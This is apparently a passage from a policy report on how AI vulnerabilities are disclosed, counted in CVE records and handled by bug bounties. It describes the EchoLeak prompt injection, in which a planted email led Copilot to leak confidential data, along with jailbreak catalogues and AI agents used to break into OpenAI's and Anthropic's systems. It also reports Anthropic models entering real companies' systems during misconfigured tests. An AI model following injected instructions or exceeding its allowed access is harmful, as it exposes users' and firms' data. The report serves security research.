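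Anyone who read the early posts about ChatGPT's strange behaviour could reproduce the trick in August 2023, but the public didn't know why it mattered until November. OpenAI could also have read those posts several weeks before it received the report.

### Why the lags can't settle the question

The table leaves out unpublished flaws, and some people hold large collections of them. 0DIN, a company that buys jailbreaks from researchers, tested its catalogue on three Anthropic models and reported the results in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. It found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and at least 11 for Fable 5, which it lost access to before it had finished testing. The drop suggests progress, but 0DIN still knew of at least 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 while the news covered one.

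Long lags are especially likely to be missing from a table of published flaws. Suppose researchers find ten flaws in January 2025 and publish five after three months and the rest after three years. A table compiled at the end of 2026 would give an average lag of three months, although the true average is almost 20 months. Widely used chatbots have existed only since late 2022, so hardly any of their flaws could have a lag like the 6.9-year average life that RAND found for secret software exploits.

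Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws both missed, but it would probably give too low a number for jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues rejected it for memorised text because some passages come out of a model much more readily than others and the estimate was far too low.

The first person known to have found a flaw may not have been the first to find it, and in ordinary software researchers can sometimes check. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) recounts how Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and one for 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, which helps explain why researchers agree to wait before publishing a flaw.

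Only the company that runs a closed model can look up when someone first triggered a flaw in it, because only the company has records of what customers typed. OpenAI could in principle search its old logs, if it kept them, for the first person who got ChatGPT to recite its training data. No such search is possible for an open-weight model, because there is no central log. The public could therefore have much better discovery dates for flaws in closed models than in open ones, but only if the developers chose to publish them.

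Closed models also change without notice. In autumn 2025 the MATS author found Grok 4 one of the easiest models to jailbreak, but in later tests the same jailbreak worked on only 11% of requests. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, may have fixed this jailbreak or improved its safeguards generally, but it hasn't confirmed either. Someone who first tested Grok 4 in 2026 would have concluded that it had always been fairly resistant.

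Companies sometimes withdraw closed models before outsiders finish testing them. Ahmed and colleagues noticed on 29 November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, ten days before their agreed delay ended. Anthropic later retired the model altogether, before the MATS author could finish testing it. Outsiders will never find any flaws they hadn't already found in it by then, whereas people can still search Vicuna for flaws years after its release.

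Outsiders briefly had a way to detect some of these changes. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the leak they found could also reveal certain kinds of updates to a closed model. OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features behind the leak, which protected their models' parameters but also made such checks more expensive.

The last bias is that prominent models tend to be tested sooner. Within about a week of Fable 5's release, Pliny had claimed a jailbreak and Franco had submitted a report. It might take months for anyone to test a little-known model with the same weaknesses. Because the most prominent models are mostly closed, flaws in closed models could seem to come out faster than flaws in open ones. But heavy use alone doesn't expose a flaw, as the billion hours people spent with ChatGPT showed.

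These biases don't all point the same way. Silent fixes and model retirements remove flaws from the record of closed models only, probably the flaws that would have taken longest to come out. The extra attention to closed models brings their other flaws to light sooner. Nobody can correct the lags for these biases without knowing how large each one is.

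## What do public vulnerability records count, and what do they miss?

Researchers have published dates for only a handful of flaws in AI models, but the CVE catalogue of known software vulnerabilities gained 48,171 entries in 2025, by Gamblin's count in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The catalogue includes flaws in both open-source AI tools and closed developers' products, but comparing the totals would be misleading because it mostly lists flaws in software that people install. It includes far fewer flaws in hosted services and almost no jailbreaks.

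### How a flaw gets a CVE

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it to the organisation authorised to number it, usually the vendor. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), that organisation decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit to expose data, tamper with it or stop the product from working. If it decides that the report does, it can reserve a number immediately. After making the flaw public, it has 72 hours to publish a record, which must name an affected product, the type of flaw and a public source of information.

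The vendor gets the first chance to assign a CVE number, but it can't always stop others from assigning one. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, has someone else number it. When a vendor can't issue numbers and won't request one, MITRE accepts requests from the person who found the flaw. Since August 2026, researchers no longer have to open a formal dispute when a vendor admits an unpublished flaw but declines to number it.

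The rules recommend publishing and numbering any flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires anyone besides the vendor to act or assess the risk. Publishing other flaws is optional, and nobody may number a flaw that will stay secret. A company can therefore follow the rules without disclosing a modest flaw that it finds and fixes on its own servers.

The developers of open-source AI tools have less choice about disclosing flaws. vLLM and Ollama run language models, Ray spreads AI work across many computers, and LangChain helps developers build applications around models. People install their own copies of these tools, so developers have to announce a flaw to get anyone to update. Outsiders can also search the code for flaws without asking permission.

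Most of the flaws in public vulnerability records are ordinary software flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to language models. The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. In unsafe deserialization, a program loads data in a way that lets an attacker run code. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, had a flaw of this kind. The study found no type of programming mistake specific to language models. A closed developer that runs vLLM on its own servers would have the same flaw, but public records would list it under vLLM.

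The catalogue also leaves out most security discussions in open AI projects. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 such discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 300 at most, had a CVE number. Many of the others were probably questions, duplicates or problems too minor to get a CVE number, so they don't represent 300,000 missing flaws.

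### Cloud services that customers can't patch

Since version 4.0 of the rules (May 2024), no authority may refuse a number only because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. The record for a product that exists only as a hosted service must have a tag indicating that. But vendors still decide whether to publish most flaws that customers don't need to fix.

Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install, and Google Cloud announced a similar policy that November. But OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2025 is to assign CVEs to flaws in software it distributes and generally not to flaws on its servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so those its own testers find may never receive a CVE.

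Whether an OpenAI flaw gets a CVE can depend on whether it is on the company's servers. In September 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) described a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that let an attacker run code on the computer of a user who opened a malicious file or web page. That flaw has a CVE, and OpenAI issued an update. Uzonyi's *URGENT* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed one customer's data to another. OpenAI fixed it and paid $2,000, and the report is public on Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bounties. Under OpenAI's policy, a flaw like this on its servers would not normally get a CVE.

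### EchoLeak, from report to publication

The best-known CVE for a hosted AI product is CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak. It is a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

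To exploit the flaw, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. Copilot could read the email while looking for information, follow the instructions in it and pass confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May, and customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June, about five months after the discovery. In a press release on Business Wire, Aim called EchoLeak the first AI vulnerability to receive a "no-action CVE" from Microsoft. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. It also reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had exploited the flaw, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

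In a one-sentence official description quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Without Aim's report, the public would have known what an attacker could achieve but very little about how the attack worked.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In each product, an assistant had access to private data, read text from strangers and could send information out.

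For comparison, the security company Wiz found the previous year that someone who could reach a server running Ollama, which is open source, could take control of the server. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-37032.

| | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2024-37032 in Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| Finder told the vendor | January 2025 | 5 May 2024 |
| Vendor released a fix | May 2025 | 8 May 2024 |
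| Finder published the details | 11 June 2025 | 24 June 2024 |
| Time from report to publication | about 5 months | 50 days |
| What users had to do | nothing | install a new version |

Ollama's developers released a fix within three days, while Microsoft took about four months. One pair of flaws can't show that open tools generally get fixed faster. Ollama's mistake in handling file names was probably much easier to correct than an assistant's tendency to follow instructions in emails. Ollama's fix also took longer to reach users than Microsoft's, and Wiz could still find many vulnerable servers online in June. Because Ollama's code is public, attackers could have studied the fix for weeks before Wiz explained the flaw.

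### Do jailbreaks qualify?

Jailbreaks almost never get a CVE. OpenAI's policy excludes them and directs people to report them elsewhere. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the catalogue, discussed draft guidance from its AI working group on when flaws in AI systems should get a CVE. The working group thought most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

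The chipmaker NVIDIA makes the fullest case for not assigning CVEs to models. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, it argues that a model that answers a jailbreak is calculating its output as it was built to do, and that the fault lies with an application that failed to detect or limit the request. It treats memorised training data and stolen parameters the same way. NVIDIA proposes two tests for giving a model a CVE: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the flaw is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it. It thinks model flaws almost never meet either test. Its one possible exception is a model whose training data has been deliberately poisoned, since users could identify the affected weights and stop using them.

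The second test is stricter about jailbreaks than it needs to be. Models aren't all vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, as the MATS researcher's prompt showed, so a record listing the model versions a jailbreak works on could help a company choose between them. Deciding what should get its own number is difficult, though, because one jailbreak can be reworded in many ways.

The rules don't mention jailbreaks. Their definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include breaking an unwritten security policy, and under them authorities should assign a number when they can't decide. But a clause revised in August 2026 advises against counting ways around "inherently imperfect detection", unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific mistake. A classifier that screens requests for harmful content is imperfect detection by almost any reading, so most ways around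 one probably don't count as vulnerabilities.

Some prompt injections qualify for the catalogue. A record reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes one in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The record lists the affected versions and puts the flaw in a category created for text that a program passes to a language model without making it safe. EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw both fit the catalogue because each let an attacker misuse a particular product in a way its vendor could block.

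Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a standard severity score like the one for software flaws, because developers will never eliminate them all. Until someone maintains a comparable record for jailbreaks, public vulnerability counts will mostly leave out the model itself, the layer that private weights are most likely to protect.

### How many AI-related CVEs are there?

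The number of AI-related vulnerabilities in public records depends mainly on how "AI-related" is defined. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, about 4.4% of all CVEs published that year. This is 34.6% more than the year before, which implies roughly 1,580 for 2024. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) searched NIST's vulnerability database for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, leaving out secondary tools such as website plugins with AI features. It found four for all of 2024, all of them prompt injections, so the two totals for that year differ by a factor of almost 400.

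Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts by vendor, covering more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors, and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. To clarify the categories, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had AI agents sort the CVEs of 2021 to 2025 into three groups: flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the software that AI systems depend on, and attacks on the AI itself. Only the last group would help compare models.

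A few heavily studied packages can also dominate a vulnerability count. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that reported vulnerabilities in the packages that language-model projects depend on peaked in 2021, largely because of a few core packages such as TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Reports then declined while the number of affected packages kept rising, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that AI software was becoming safer.

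The number of CVEs also depends on how much work people can do. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* explains that hundreds of organisations issue CVE identifiers, and that their staff argue about what qualifies and which reports to handle first. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of that year's growth to open-source projects getting their first serious security attention.

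Companies also have unpublished findings. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ken Williams of Broadcom said that AI tools were finding many more flaws in both open and closed software. He added that companies sometimes found a flaw themselves and received an outside report of it months later. Capture-recapture estimates depend on such overlaps.

AI companies may soon issue more CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI developers could assign them to flaws they find in other organisations' products, provided the vendor doesn't issue its own CVEs. Anyone who counts CVEs by issuer could then mistake these for flaws in the AI companies' own products.

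### Two break-ins at closed developers

In 2026, two groups of outside researchers got into company systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both cases involved ordinary software that any large company uses, rather than a flaw in the ChatGPT or Claude models.

On 25 July, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code while taking part in its bug bounty programme. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which ran on Discourse, another company's product. Discourse used an outdated image-processing library, libheif, and a flaw in it gave the researchers control of the forum's server. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, then let them act as an OpenAI employee.

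The employee's account had access to OpenAI's private code repository. The researchers proposed a harmless change to prove they had got in, then stopped without studying or downloading the code. According to Hacktron's *About*, they reached employee accounts within 72 hours of starting. Hacktron refers to the accounts of several employees, while Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, mentions one employee's ChatGPT account.

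Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the code that exploited the image library, after an older Claude model failed. The researchers had permission to use a version of Claude with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that using the models cost less than $3,000.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500. InfoCity explains that the payment covered only the sign-in flaw, because the forum software was outside the bounty's scope. Hacktron's *Media* dates the company's public account to 18 September, 55 days after the break-in. Hacktron's *Contact* announces a later partnership with OpenAI to find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

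This break-in would barely show in a count of OpenAI's CVEs. Under CVE rules, a CVE for the image-processing flaw would be listed under libheif, and OpenAI doesn't normally assign CVEs to flaws in its own servers, such as the one in its sign-in system.

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting programme, got into some of Anthropic's business systems that autumn. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers failed for a few days, then used AI agents, which got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and internal messages.

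Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach the model weights, Anthropic's source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

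In early October, Cathedral reported the break-in through Anthropic's bounty programme and also told the makers of the business software, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's coverage. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. The Post published the story on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, so the public learned of the break-in within about a month of the report.

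Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and that it exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thinks they exposed a weakness in how Anthropic manages outside software suppliers. Settling whether Cathedral broke the rules would require a full record of what its agents did.

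Nobody has named the business software, for security reasons. Even if its makers publish CVEs, outsiders may be unable to connect them to Anthropic.

Both break-ins matter for openness because a closed model stays closed only while its developer can keep intruders away from the weights. Neither shows how well a model resists jailbreaks.

### What AI-specific databases record

Several databases try to cover what the CVE catalogue leaves out, but each collects something different.

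| Database | What one entry describes |
|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | A vulnerability in a particular product |
| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | A weakness in an AI model, dataset or system |
| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method that attackers use against AI systems, or a case study of an attack |

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's public website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. By comparison, FAR.AI's researchers found more than 400 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 alone. Volunteers submit AVID's entries, which cover weaknesses from a system's development, not problems that arise in use.

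Incident databases record cases of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to classify news stories. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) concerns Anthropic models that got into real companies' systems because someone had set up the tests incorrectly. The entry lists the industry, the people affected and the types of harm, which were economic and reputational. Such records are useful for studying the effects of AI, but a flaw that nobody has exploited wouldn't appear in them, and one flaw could lead to many incidents.

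A single ATLAS entry on prompt injection applies to thousands of products, open and closed, so readers can learn almost nothing about any one product from the number of entries.

### What a difference in counts can show

Two products with the same flaws can have different CVE counts. Suppose two companies sell the same AI assistant, built on the same model and code. One gives customers a copy to install, and the other runs it on its own servers. Researchers report the same eight jailbreaks and 12 software flaws to both companies, and three of the software flaws are critical. The first company publishes 12 CVEs, one for each software flaw. The second publishes none if it follows a policy like OpenAI's, or three if it assigns CVEs only to critical flaws in its cloud service.

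Real comparisons are even less reliable, because people also search some products for flaws more thoroughly than others. vLLM could have many more CVEs than a hosted chatbot for that reason alone.

Individual records are more informative than totals. A CVE is good evidence that a particular flaw existed, unless the record is marked as disputed, and users of an open-source tool can use it to find which versions to replace. Evidence that attackers have used a flaw is even more informative. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports known exploitation of AI products in the first half of 2026, including tools for building models and software agents. But a lack of known exploitation is weaker evidence of security for a hosted service, because the company that runs it may be the only one able to see an attack.

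Comparing counts can also be reasonable when the products are similar. If two open-source tools do the same job, attract similar attention and publish their flaws in the same way, one may have fewer recorded flaws because its code is better. A hosted service may have no CVEs because its vendor doesn't issue them, so that is the first thing to check.

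## Which flaws do vendors accept reports of, and what must they disclose?

Someone usually has to report a flaw to the vendor before it can get a CVE number, and vendors publish rules on which reports they want. Vendors with rules for AI flaws nearly always accept reports that their product exposes another customer's data. Few accept jailbreaks through their public programmes, though OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some in programmes that researchers must apply to join. The main laws require developers to report serious incidents to officials, but they seldom cover flaws that nobody has used to do harm.

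### A study of 264 AI vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the reporting rules of 264 companies up to August 2025. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including generative models, coding assistants and data-analysis platforms. They looked for each company's rules in its security contact file (a standard web page for this purpose), on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches.

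The study found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36%. It may have missed a few reporting channels, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Among companies that develop generative models, 48% mentioned AI flaws. Only 8% of these developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

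The researchers divided what the 48 companies wrote about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. Two of them separately sorted the same 100 passages and agreed well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement). One of the two then sorted the rest. The companies' rules contained 140 statements that a particular type of flaw was in scope, meaning the company would consider a report of it, or out of scope. The table shows some of these types.

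| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
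| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from very few statements. If two of the companies that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the share accepting jailbreaks would have been 45% instead of 27%. The percentages also leave out companies that never mentioned the flaw, and only three of the 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreaks.

Companies generally accept reports of flaws that break a security rule they already had, whatever technique the attacker uses. If an assistant shows one customer's files to another, it hardly matters whether the cause was a database bug or an instruction planted in an email. Companies are much less consistent about accepting reports that a model said something it shouldn't.

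Piao and colleagues don't separate open-weight developers from closed ones, but one flaw in the table, model extraction, mainly concerns closed models. It threatens companies' own property and is one of the AI flaws they most readily accept reports of.

### Why companies exclude some flaws

Eight companies excluded AI problems that had no demonstrable impact. Seven said the supposed flaws were expected behaviour, five said such problems can't be reproduced reliably, and four said the risk was low. Two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch such flaws directly.

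Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason is convincing if a user gets a chatbot to swear, but much weaker if the user wants help with a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk. The second is probably true, but vendors accept reports of bugs in ordinary software even though nobody expects to remove them all.

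OpenAI argues in its bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is partly true, since a reworded jailbreak often works after a company has blocked the original. But individual reports are clearly of some use to OpenAI, which reproduced and blocked specific jailbreaks that AISI reported before GPT-5.6's launch.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three groups:

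- **Proactive (46 companies).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, had detailed rules for AI flaws or actively encouraged reports. Another 29 simply listed AI products or flaws in their ordinary rules. The other eight, including OpenAI, kept AI issues out of the formal programme but gave researchers a separate form or address.
- **Silent (115 companies).** These accepted reports of flaws but didn't mention AI.
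- **Restrictive (103 companies).** Nearly all of these had no reporting channel of any kind. Only seven explicitly refused reports of AI flaws, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its rules don't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its rules, but it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 companies whose rules didn't mention AI flaws used bounty platforms whose forms include options for them, but a researcher filling in the form couldn't tell whether the company would accept the report.

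### How late were the rules?

Tripadvisor introduced the first rule that mentioned AI in December 2018, excluding its AI product from its bug bounty. Piao and colleagues used archived web pages and the platforms' change logs to find 205 later or similar changes at 46 companies. About 70% of the mentions of AI dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the AI incidents and 46% of the academic papers they examined.

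Vendors added some flaws to their reporting rules many years after researchers described them. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

The study finds a much shorter delay for prompt injection, partly because it dates a rule on the subject at Asana, a work-management software company, to 2020. That date is doubtful, because Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Still, Google (2023) was accepting reports of some prompt injections by October 2023, about a year after the term appeared, which is far shorter than the seven-year delay for model extraction.

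A company that adopted a rule late may still have accepted earlier reports under its general terms or found the flaws in its own testing.

The rules also cover different problems from those that reach the news. Piao and colleagues compared the rules with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for about 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overstates the share of misinformation and understates the share of flaws that companies fix quietly.

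### What the leading closed developers accept

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude jailbreaks from their main public bug bounties, but they differ in which other flaws they accept and where they send reports that the bounties don't cover.

OpenAI has two public programmes. The older one covers security flaws and considers a model's answers only if they have a further security impact that OpenAI can verify. The second, which OpenAI (2026) added on 25 March 2026, covers safety problems that might not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, although OpenAI has a private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology.

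The 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it could exclude serious flaws. If an injection works 30% of the time, an attacker who emails it to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail could expect to hijack about 300 assistants. OpenAI may consider flaws outside its list case by case, if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI could take a specific step to fix them.

Anthropic has separate channels for software flaws and jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers its websites and apps but excludes adversarial testing of its models. The May 2026 rules for its public bounty limit the programme to infrastructure and code. Both documents give an email address for reporting jailbreaks. A separate programme pays researchers it has admitted for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, and Anthropic has also opened a programme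 for cyberattack jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.

Researchers in the biology programme have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), they can't reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because a reworded version of a fixed jailbreak might still work. But the public might never hear of a universal jailbreak that a researcher was paid for reporting.

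For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. OpenAI asks researchers to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. Neither company sets a firm date after which researchers may publish anyway.

Bounty rules can also determine whether something counts as a flaw. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. It also says it will probably close reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. A count of accepted reports would therefore include few of these flaws while Anthropic was dealing with a group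 of them.

In 2023, Google accepted reports of prompt injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts or property, but not of jailbreaks in a user's own session. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google then moved AI issues into a new programme, announced on 6 October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google still encourages people to report them. It probably excludes fewer prompt injections than this suggests, because it also classifies attacks by their effects, such as changing a victim's account or leaking private data.

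Government testers can report flaws to vendors outside public programmes. Between May and August 2025, for example, OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI. Some of them led OpenAI to fix its products or improve its classifiers.

### Do open-weight developers accept more?

There is little sign that open-weight developers are more willing than closed ones to accept jailbreak reports. Meta was among the nine most supportive companies in the Edinburgh study, but it excluded some AI problems because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". DeepSeek made much the same distinction as OpenAI when it responded to a report in April 2025.

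That month, CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that each worked on many companies' products with almost no change in wording. The first affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and services from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. The second affected all of these except Meta's. CERT/CC considered this a systemic weakness and reported that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks.

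DeepSeek replied that its model had made up the internal information it seemed to reveal. The company called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and said it didn't involve a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected vendors in the text of its record, but the record's status field lists DeepSeek's products as not affected by the first jailbreak, which would mislead a reader who checked only that field.

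The notice doesn't list Alibaba or Z.ai, which also publish leading open-weight models. This may only mean that nobody reported trying the jailbreaks on them. The notice concerns online services rather than downloaded models.

A vendor's reporting rules matter less when outsiders have the model's weights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) observed that most independent testing focused on Meta's and OpenAI's models. Llama was popular because researchers could attack it on their own computers without risking account suspension. Meta's terms let it withdraw a researcher's permission to use Llama 2 at its discretion, but it had no practical way to take back the downloaded copy.

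People who find flaws can also report them to the sites that distribute open models. Hugging Face, one such site, was another of the nine most supportive companies, and it invites reports of kinds of attack it hasn't listed.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a closed model for jailbreaks usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company can suspend the researcher's account, and in the United States it might also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who types an unusual request into a chatbot, but the uncertainty alone can deter people from testing.

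Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material.

They also report that fear of suspension leads some researchers to delay publishing or share their results only with close contacts, and others to study milder attacks than they otherwise would. This evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who had gone ahead with such work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. If this account is right, researchers knew about some flaws in closed models earlier than the publication dates suggest.

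A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds:

- **A legal safe harbour** would be a company's promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith. They would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbour** would protect researchers' accounts. The company could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

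One objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what someone had done, which a court could examine afterwards. An attacker who sold a jailbreak wouldn't qualify. This is a good answer for lawsuits, but it works less well for account suspensions. If someone asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the company has to decide whether to suspend their account before anyone can know what they will do with the answer.

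Approval in advance would help with that problem, because a university would vouch for its researchers and answer for any misuse. But it would favour people backed by institutions, and would probably do little for a pseudonymous researcher like Pliny the Liberator.

Companies and researchers also disagree about who should judge good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, and Longpre and colleagues consider removing this condition the most important part of a legal safe harbour. Without that change, a researcher who embarrasses a company depends on that company's opinion of their motives. The companies presumably want to keep the power to act against someone who follows the rules as written but still does damage.

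OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. By November 2025, its bounty rules protected research on model issues but offered no rewards for reporting them. Under Anthropic's May 2026 rules, protection still depends on the company's "sole determination" of good faith.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by several of the same researchers, concluded that none of the seven developers they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 people had signed an open letter asking for such protection in March 2024. Many leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

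In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests an assistant built on another developer's model might need both companies to adopt it.

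### Who should receive a report that affects several companies?

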